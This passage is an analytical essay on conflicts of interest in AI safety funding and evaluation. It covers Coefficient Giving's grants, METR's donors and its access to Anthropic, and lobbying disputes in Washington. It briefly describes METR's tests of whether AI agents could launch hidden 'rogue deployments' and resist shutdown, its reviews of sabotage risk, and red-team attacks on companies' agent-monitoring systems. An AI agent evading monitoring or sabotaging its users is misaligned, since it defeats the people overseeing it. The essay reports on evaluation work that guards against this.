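PauseAI US has never had that kind of support. Manifund's *PauseAI US* shows that the group withdrew $100,000 in donations from the platform about two years ago, including a single gift of $90,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute have since funded it. Elmore projected an annual budget of $440,000, with a staff of three, and hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. That is about a quarter of one per cent of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, so a shortage of money can't explain the refusal.

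Many other things could explain a refusal to fund PauseAI US. One forum user told Elmore that a funder might refuse because it strongly opposed a project or because the project only just missed the bar. Another thought that reasonable people disagreed about how the public would receive a pause movement, how much safety work is possible inside the companies, and how likely a catastrophe is. A grantmaker who disagreed with Elmore on those questions could turn down PauseAI US for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. Some of Elmore's sympathisers also found her manner needlessly hostile, although one reader thought it attracted people who were tired of the movement's caution.

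Elmore answered that most people in effective altruism reject a pause because they fear losing their reputation with the industry and their access to it. This explanation is more plausible than her claim that Open Philanthropy serves Anthropic. A funder with no favourite among the companies could avoid protesters because it wants all of the companies to keep talking to its grantees. That would still discourage criticism, and it would give people who want a pause a good reason to look for other donors.

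Open Philanthropy had funded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but that doesn't show how the funder would have treated a campaign for a pause. The $176,000 grant that Longterm Wiki records was for educational materials about AI risk and dates from November 2020, more than two years before the letter.

Michael Dickens, a donor, wrote in the comments on *Where I am donating in 2024* that, as far as he could tell, Open Philanthropy had not explicitly ruled out any strategy for reducing AI risk. In the same discussion, an Open Philanthropy employee pointed out that the funder had recently recommended a grant to Palisade, one of Dickens's top five choices. This is some evidence that independent donors and Open Philanthropy can favour the same groups, but the LessWrong writer would object that Palisade had mostly caused trouble for Meta.

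Among long-standing grantees, 80,000 Hours is a better test. Open Philanthropy continued to fund the group into 2025, after 80,000 Hours had sharpened its warnings about working at the frontier companies. But 80,000 Hours still advertised some of their jobs and praised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Habryka had said that this sort of mixture of criticism and support was safe, so both he and Muehlhauser would have predicted the renewed funding.

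The two accounts differ on what happens to a grantee that tells Anthropic by name to stop building frontier models and then asks Coefficient for more money. There seems to be no clear public case of such a group keeping its grant, or of one losing it for making that demand.

### Why silence is hard to measure

Even a complete list of grants would not show whether funded groups feel free to criticise the companies, because people can censor themselves without anyone threatening them. Suppose a group has a budget of $2 million and gets 60 per cent of it from one funder, the share that MIRI expected in 2020. Its director believes that a blunt attack on Anthropic would add 5 percentage points to the chance of losing that $1.2 million. The expected cost is $60,000, and the attack would bring in no money. The director may be wrong about the funder but will still keep quiet, and the funder will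 make the grant as usual.

The resulting list would look the same if nobody in the field had anything harsh to say. It also leaves out people who never applied. Testimony is imperfect evidence too, because those who speak most freely, like Habryka and Elmore, have often already lost the funding or never had it. They have less to fear, but also more reason to resent the funder.

In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for major donors, recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Any charity might ask this about its largest donor, but Lewars worries that many of Coefficient's grantees could not find another majority funder if it left, so a single programme officer can virtually decide whether they survive. He admits to a conflict of interest, since donors who want to set up alternatives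 might hire him. *Incoming money, integrity and collective action problems* claims, by contrast, that grantees in effective altruism are unusually frank with grantmakers. Both could be right, because people may tell a programme officer privately what they think of Anthropic and still not publish it.

An anonymous survey would be the most direct way to find out whether grantees hold back criticism. An outside researcher could ask them whether they had softened or dropped a criticism of a named company in the past year, and whether they did so because of a funder, a job they hoped to get, access to models, or second thoughts about the criticism. If groups that relied heavily on Coefficient held back more often than similar groups with several donors, that would support the critics.

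The field is so small that survey respondents might fear someone would recognise their answers. To get around this, researchers sometimes give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus the sensitive one, and ask only how many are true of them. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who would admit to the sensitive statement. But with 100 respondents and a typical standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error would be about 39 percentage points. Coefficient made only 226 AI safety grants in 2025, by Manifund's count, so an ordinary survey run by someone the grantees trust would be more useful.

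Coefficient could also publish its reasons for refusing applications, at least as totals. It could report how many projects its staff thought too weak, how many they liked but Good Ventures declined, and how many they turned down because of the risk to someone's reputation. If most guesses about refusals are wrong, as Muehlhauser says, these figures would help correct them. Moskovitz has argued against explaining particular decisions because, he says, people use any new information to attack him, and he would "choose to be less legible instead". His reluctance is understandable after the arguments he has had, but totals would expose him much less than explanations of individual cases. Coefficient now features only selected grants on its funds' pages, according to the discussion that Dalva started, so outsiders know less than they used to even about successful applications.

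More independent funders would reduce the problem whether or not anyone measured it. If each funder has a probability *p* of supporting a certain critic and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* funders says yes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 20 per cent, the critic has a 20 per cent chance of being funded with one funder and an 89 per cent chance with ten. The same formula applies to bad ideas. If each funder has a 5 per cent chance of backing a harmful project by mistake, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten will. Lewars takes this danger seriously, especially in AI safety, and suggests having a few large, professional funders that share information.

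Real funders are less independent than the formula assumes. Moskovitz helps fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Other people choose the grants there, which gives critics more places to apply, but many of those places would lose funding if he changed his mind. Donors with separate fortunes would help more, though those who made their money from Anthropic might not help its critics.

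## METR's independence from Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is one of the best-known groups that test unreleased AI models, work that requires both donors' money and the cooperation of the companies that own the models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that groups like METR work inside AI companies. Two days later, a post that drew nearly 5 million views accused METR of depending on the rising value of Anthropic's shares.

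### What METR does and who pays for it

METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. One of its best-known measures is the length of the tasks an agent can complete by itself, in hours of human work. METR also studies whether agents might do things nobody intended and whether anyone would catch them, and it reviews companies' own reports on the risks of their models.

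METR began as ARC Evals, a team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The center hired Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, to lead the team, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, and it took the name METR that December. A week after the announcement, it published a post explaining why it found responsible scaling policies promising. Anthropic adopted the first version of its own policy, also in September. METR says it prototyped the idea behind such policies, so it now checks companies against a kind of rule it helped design. It might therefore be slow to conclude that these policies don't work, regardless of who funds it.

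The team's early tests gave outsiders much less assurance than many people assumed. It tested GPT-4 and an early Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to make its findings public. It could not give GPT-4 further training to bring out hidden abilities, and it never saw the final version before release. METR later asked people not to describe this work as an audit. Other evaluators had similar limits. The 2024 discussion *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quotes Google DeepMind's account of giving outside groups a few weeks with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The groups could switch off its safety filters but could not look inside the model.

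METR gets most of its money from donations. It says it has never accepted funding from an AI company, and it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew and Packard foundations, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

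The companies normally charge for using their models by the token, a unit of text, but they give METR tokens for free. METR calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for both engineering and tests. With $71 million in new commitments, it could probably pay for much of its use of released models. But it can't buy access to unreleased models or a company's internal records, and the company can refuse access to either at any time.

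Apollo Research, another evaluator, has chosen a different model. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It has published four rules to limit the resulting conflicts:

- It refuses payment that depends on the outcome of its work.
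- It refuses other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation takes no part in evaluating it.
- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

The rule on grants may not cover pooled industry money, such as Apollo's grant from the AI Safety Fund. None of the rules can remove an evaluator's hope of another contract. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but the law requires many companies to have an audit, and auditors follow common standards. A company that dislikes its AI evaluator can usually hire a more lenient one or go without. METR's rules protect it from that pressure better than Apollo's do, but they leave it reliant on donors, some of whom may own shares in the companies it assesses.

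### The dispute of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei named METR as an example of such an evaluator and committed Anthropic to providing this access whether or not other companies did.

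In his essay, Anthropic's CEO described giving the evaluators desks, badges and company computers, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). They would publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt the approach too (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

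The New York Post then reported on personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Some of the ties around METR had been public for years. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* notes that Christiano and Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, Amodei's future brother-in-law. But these ties involve Christiano, who founded the organisation that METR left in 2023, and not the people who run METR today.

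Bias is more likely to come from METR's staff. They include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as El Destape reports, so some may have to judge former colleagues. METR's staff page also lists Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated OpenAI with two METR researchers while he was at Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee. The field is very small, but its members have worked at competing companies, so not all of their friendships would bias them towards Anthropic.

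David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Kevin Bass (2026), a Substack writer, made the most detailed attack in a post on X on 14 September, which he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass wrote that METR was "financially dependent" on Anthropic's success through shares that Dustin Moskovitz had put into Good Ventures. He concluded, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He also claimed that the same fortune pays for journalism about the dangers of AI, and that this journalism creates demand for evaluators like METR. He called on Congress to investigate.

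Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* collected the replies without vouching for Bass's claims. Moskovitz wrote, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. One commenter objected that this missed the spirit of the complaint and added that a Coefficient board member who gave METR a lot of money would have a direct conflict of interest, but did not name any such member.

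METR states in its conflict policy that it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company. If that is true, Bass's remark about the payroll is wrong in its ordinary sense. But a donor can have an interest in a company without being part of it, so the policy does not settle whether METR indirectly depends on Anthropic's shares.

### From Anthropic's shares to METR's budget

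Bass's argument is a chain:

1. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation owns a large stake in Anthropic.
2. The stake makes up most of the foundation's wealth.
3. The foundation's money pays for METR, directly or through other funders.
4. A harsh report from METR could reduce the value of the stake.
5. METR therefore cannot afford to be harsh.

Moskovitz has confirmed that the foundation owns Anthropic shares, but its exact holding is not public. Protos cites Forbes reports that the couple moved a stake into an unnamed non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and that it was worth about $500 million by that November. Forbes later estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8 per cent of Anthropic. The company raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, so the stake was then worth at most

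0.008 × $965 billion = $7.72 billion.

Bass treats this maximum as a minimum when he writes that the shares are worth "more than $7.7 billion". Good Ventures Foundation's latest available tax filing doesn't show their value, because it names hundreds of public stocks but groups private investments under general headings, without naming Anthropic.

The same filing, which lists total assets of $10.1 billion, makes it doubtful that Anthropic shares are most of the foundation's wealth. If that total included the stake at $500 million, and nothing else has changed since, valuing it at $7.72 billion instead would bring the total to about $17.3 billion, with 45 per cent in Anthropic. If the filing left the stake out, the share would be 43 per cent. On these figures, Bass is wrong to call the stake a majority, though not by much, and most foundations would be uneasy about having two-fifths of their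 money in one company.

Even if Moskovitz gets no personal benefit, his foundation could give away more if Anthropic does well. He therefore has the same reason to want Anthropic to succeed as employees who have pledged their shares to charity.

The claim that this money pays for METR is the weakest part of the argument. METR does not list Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters. Open Philanthropy appears to have recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when METR's team was still part of the center. That was well before Moskovitz moved the shares, and the amount is small compared with what METR has raised since.

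Bass also accuses the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism of depending on Anthropic's shares, and his claim is much better supported there. Protos reports that Coefficient's grants database lists two awards to Tarbell totaling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says its donors do not control its reporting.

Coefficient could still have given money to METR, even though it isn't on METR's list. The list ends with "many others", and Coefficient's database has omitted at least one very large grant. But METR thanks several individual donors by name, so it would be strange to leave out the largest funder in the field if it had given money.

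Some of Moskovitz's money could still reach METR through other funders. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support, and Moskovitz is paying $29 million towards that fund's main 2026 round. Even the full $29 million would be only 41 per cent of the $71 million that METR raised in six months, and METR could not have received all of it if the round's many grantees shared the money in roughly the usual way. Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds, which METR also lists, are another possible route.

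Bass overlooked a more direct financial link between Anthropic's shares and METR. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor for most of its history, was an early investor in Anthropic and spends his gains from AI on safety work. Some of METR's money may well come from gains on AI shares, but the more likely source is Tallinn, who has publicly expressed doubts about Anthropic.

Even if the foundation did fund METR, the effect on METR's budget would probably be small. Suppose that 10 per cent of METR's income came from Good Ventures, and that a harsh report cut Anthropic's value by a tenth. The foundation would lose up to $772 million, or about 4.5 per cent of $17.3 billion. If it reduced all its grants in proportion, METR's income would fall by

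0.10 × 0.045 = 0.0045, or 0.45 per cent.

On $71 million, that is about $320,000. If the foundation were angry enough to stop funding METR altogether, METR would lose $7.1 million on the same assumptions, a loss it would notice but could survive. METR would be as dependent as Bass claims only if it got most of its money from the foundation, and the public evidence suggests it doesn't.

It is also uncertain how much METR's reports affect Anthropic's value. In March 2026, METR published several new vulnerabilities that one of its staff had found in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. This is weak evidence that ordinary criticism from METR does not frighten investors, since they had many other things to consider. A finding that a new model was too dangerous to release would matter far more to them.

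Another difficulty with Bass's criticism is that it accuses METR of two conflicting biases. Wanting to protect Anthropic's value would give METR a reason to play down the danger of Anthropic's models, while wanting more work for evaluators would give it a reason to exaggerate the danger of AI. METR could do both by making AI in general sound very dangerous and Anthropic sound unusually safe. Its publications would then judge OpenAI, Google and Meta more harshly than Anthropic for similar faults.

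Good Ventures could remove most of the remaining doubt by giving up its Anthropic shares. Its new default is to donate AI shares to a malaria charity. Extending that default to the Anthropic stake would remove the first link in Bass's chain, whatever route the foundation's money takes.

### The price of access

METR's need for access is a more serious problem than its donors' shareholdings, and the best evidence for this comes from METR. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them hard to detect and shut down.

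The companies gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored these models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR considered this a real improvement on earlier agreements that required it to submit some evaluations for approval.

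METR also listed the compromises it had made:

- Any company could leave the pilot without the public knowing, until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without notice.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.
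- It tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies.

METR said its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions during it, including how hard METR resisted redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

The option to leave silently is particularly worrying because the company with the worst results has the most reason to use it. The public report covers four companies, and readers could not tell if a fifth had joined and withdrawn. METR's reluctance to compare companies also makes it hard to check whether it favours Anthropic, since a fair test would compare its judgement of Anthropic with its judgements of the others.

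One reader of the report wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably true in the spring. By autumn, Amodei had made METR's presence part of his public case that Anthropic could be trusted, so METR could have embarrassed Anthropic by leaving and explaining why. This gave METR some bargaining power, but a company with less invested in its reputation for safety could still easily say no to METR.

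METR faced similar pressure when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, says that METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

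They admitted that they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted and redacted the report. An evaluator could reasonably make that choice, since a slightly softer report may be better for the public than no investigation next time, but readers can't tell how much softer the report is.

METR's confidentiality rules also limit what its staff can say informally. METR tells them to base any comment about an AI company only on public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but should avoid sweeping statements about what a company's models can do, except in official communications. These rules are a sensible way to protect secrets, but they leave some of the outsiders who know most about Anthropic less free to discuss it than other researchers are.

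### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. Two of the reviews covered sabotage, the danger that a model would secretly undermine the people using it. Two covered the risk from AI that does AI research, and one covered misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations. METR also tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

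For its review of the February 2026 report's section on automated research, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, along with a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence the public can't see, so readers can tell when they have to take METR's word for it.

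Mowshowitz summed up METR's verdict on an Anthropic risk report in autumn 2026 as questioning the method but agreeing that the risk was low. An honest evaluator might well reach that verdict, but so might one that wanted to sound critical without causing trouble. One reader of METR's first review of Anthropic, in 2025, thought the process could give a fairly accurate picture as long as companies did not brazenly lie. The reader was less sure it would work once the risks were large and the pressure greater, and saw the choice of a biased reviewer as a particular danger.

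METR's next review, published on 5 November, covered the automated research section of Anthropic's August report. The same day, apparently because of that review, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Amodei had spent the autumn asking the industry to slow down. If METR was the source, it embarrassed Anthropic three weeks after the company had announced that METR's staff were working in its offices, and while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

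The best available comparison between companies comes from two exercises in which outsiders attacked the systems that a company uses to watch its own AI agents. In March 2026, METR announced that one of its employees had spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks on OpenAI's systems and found a number of new vulnerabilities there. METR treated the two companies much alike, contrary to what Bass's theory would predict. An Anthropic employee had suggested the first exercise, so at least one person at the company wanted METR to look for faults.

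Two exercises are too few to rule out a milder bias, such as describing Anthropic more kindly, and they cover only what the companies agreed to let METR examine. But METR has repeatedly published material that Anthropic's investors would have disliked, which is evidence against Bass's claim that METR could not risk disrupting Anthropic's growth.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

Amodei had promised publication without editorial control, but on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that people working in their offices would carry secrets to competitors, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately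 describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators.

More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose any redactions or limits on access.

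The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams (CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. It set out three levels of access for outside evaluators:

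| Level | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third | METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The evaluators work separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic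 on other projects. METR said its report would describe "the scope, access, and other limitations of our work" (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*).

These terms fix much of what was wrong with the spring pilot. Under the pilot, Anthropic could decide which of its non-public facts METR disclosed, and METR reported removals only when it thought them highly relevant. Now Anthropic needs a reason from an agreed list to remove something, and METR can complain. The six can also look for problems themselves, instead of depending on what Anthropic chooses to send. Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, so it will be much harder to end quietly.

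Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement. Protos reported that the agreement Anthropic announced with METR in September was for eight weeks, whereas Amodei had proposed continuing access. An evaluator that hopes for an extension has some reason to be tactful. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even when nobody says so.

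Anthropic compares the six to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get rotating teams of resident examiners and processes refined over decades. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and leave much unexamined. He is right about the numbers, but bank examiners also work for the government, so a bank cannot send them away after a critical report. Inviting more people would not remove that difference.

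Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial condition. It is harder to see how anyone could meet the operational one, because an embedded evaluator needs the company's offices and systems to do the job. The conditions also do not address Bass's complaint, because the rule on shares covers evaluators but not their donors.

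Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, a consulting company, is a more obvious breach of its own standard. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. This direct payment became known within a week of critics raising concerns about an indirect link between METR and Anthropic's shares.

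In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication, which could matter a great deal if the delay lasted until after a model's release. METR therefore has access to both Anthropic and a competitor, which makes it less reliant on Anthropic's goodwill and gives outsiders another chance to compare how it treats the two companies.

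Amodei (2026) has since proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, as one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. If such a law let a public body choose the evaluators and barred companies from removing them, METR would no longer need to stay on good terms with Anthropic to see its models. If the law let companies choose, they could still prefer evaluators who gave them little trouble.

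## The charge in Washington that safety groups serve company interests

Kevin Bass's attack on METR was a new version of an accusation that people in Washington had been making since 2023. The accusation is that philanthropists close to the AI companies pay for experts who advise the government, and that the rules those experts favour suit the companies. Reporters first made it against Open Philanthropy. By late 2025 the usual target was Anthropic, and the accusers included a White House official.

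### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or something closely related. Richard Blumenthal, a senator who wanted the government to license AI developers, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

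The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowships. It trains people with technical backgrounds for about ten weeks, helps them find a host office, and pays them for a year or two. Open Philanthropy had started the programme itself in 2021. In its call for applicants, Open Philanthropy wrote that US policy would shape the course of AI and biotechnology, and that managing their long-term effects was one of its top priorities. It expected congressional fellows to help draft legislation. It put about $2.87 million into the first group of fellows, including grants to some of the host organisations (Open Philanthropy, 2022).

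Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, where they might write the laws that govern it. "That is a conflict of interest," he said, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. His description fits the fellow from OpenAI better than the others, whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy. Like most foundations that pay for policy fellows, Open Philanthropy had opinions about policy, but it was unusual because its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also owned shares in Anthropic at the time.

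Some of Politico's sources also feared that a focus on long-term dangers would distract Congress from immediate rules that would restrict the companies.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered both complaints in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the beginning, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. Zwetsloot, who had briefly been a contractor at OpenAI, also said that people who have worked at a big AI company are sometimes its harshest critics.

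Open Philanthropy had a larger role under the original rules than "hands-off" suggests. It had to agree before a fellow could stay for a second term, and it paid some fellows directly. Horizon became a separate organisation after the first group of fellows, and Zwetsloot expected Open Philanthropy to be one donor among several. But according to the Washington Examiner, Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, which is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first independent year.

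A funder can also have influence without giving instructions. TechCongress, a programme similar to Horizon's, received seven offers from congressional offices for every fellow it had in 2020. Offices that short of technical help will probably take whichever experts a funder will pay for, so whoever chooses the fellows affects the advice Congress hears. Horizon says it does not screen for ideology, and there is some evidence for this. It has placed fellows with nine Republican offices and six Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI.

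It is much harder to show that a fellow changed a law. The Washington Examiner's best example is Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had a Horizon fellow in his office and introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not reply when asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets federal agencies take on staff paid by outsiders. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Congress's auditors found in 2022 that the responsible office did not know how often agencies used the law. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had also paid for government science staff this way. In July 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four agencies which employees they had brought in under the law to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI.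 That was a reasonable question, and Horizon or its funders could have answered much of it by publishing a full list of placements and who paid for each.

### RAND and the executive order

Biden signed that order on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about the training and the results of their safety tests. RAND, a large research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, helped write the order.

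Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had founded the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy paid to start. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND two grants to spend at his discretion. The first, of $5.5 million, funded a policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy explained that his earlier work on technology and security had impressed it. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records the second grant, of $10.5 million, awarded in the month Biden signed the order.

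In a letter to Matheny that September, Cruz argued that Biden's executive order protected established AI companies to which RAND had personal and financial ties (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited Politico's report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. He also said that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress six weeks before Biden signed it.

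RAND did not deny being involved. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that Matheny had told staff that RAND's analysis informed "a key executive action", and that a spokesperson said RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. According to Cruz, a spokesperson later described RAND's part as initial recommendations for some provisions. That sounds like much less than substantial drafts, and RAND could have settled the matter by publishing what it sent.

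The ties to Anthropic were closer than those at Horizon. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the first gift, was on Anthropic's board that year. Matheny, who led the organisation that received it, was one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could choose some of the company's directors. That organisation helped to write rules for Anthropic. Both men had a conflict of interest, though neither role proves that the company wanted or asked for those rules.

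Cruz overstated the ties in his letter. He described Matheny as a current trustee, although Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. He also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but no AI company controls it. Much of the rest of the letter was about whether RAND had helped the government censor social media.

The order was poorly suited to protecting Anthropic, because its reporting requirement applied only above a very high threshold of computing power, which Anthropic was likely to reach and start-ups were far below. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it had little time to help or hurt anyone.

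### Sacks's accusation and OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay comparing advanced AI to something people grow and do not fully understand. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company or industry shaping regulation for its own benefit. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

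Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought this was a convenient line for people who wanted AI to move faster. He believed Clark and Dario Amodei were sincere in their fears. He is probably right, since both worried about AI long before they had a company to protect. Their sincerity is a better answer to the charge of fear-mongering than to the charge of capture, because a company can sincerely believe in a rule and still profit from it. Liron Shapira, a commentator who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but still called the company hypocritical. He argued that by building AI while warning about it, Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

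OpenAI raised a different suspicion while defending itself against Elon Musk in court. It subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it and suggested that they had some connection to him (NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025)). Several had objected to its plan to become a more conventional for-profit business. They included the San Francisco Foundation, whose work is mostly unrelated to AI, and a watchdog called the Midas Project.

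The best-known recipient of a subpoena was Encode, a group with three full-time staff that had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that Encode accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy served the subpoena at his home and that it demanded his private communications about SB 53.

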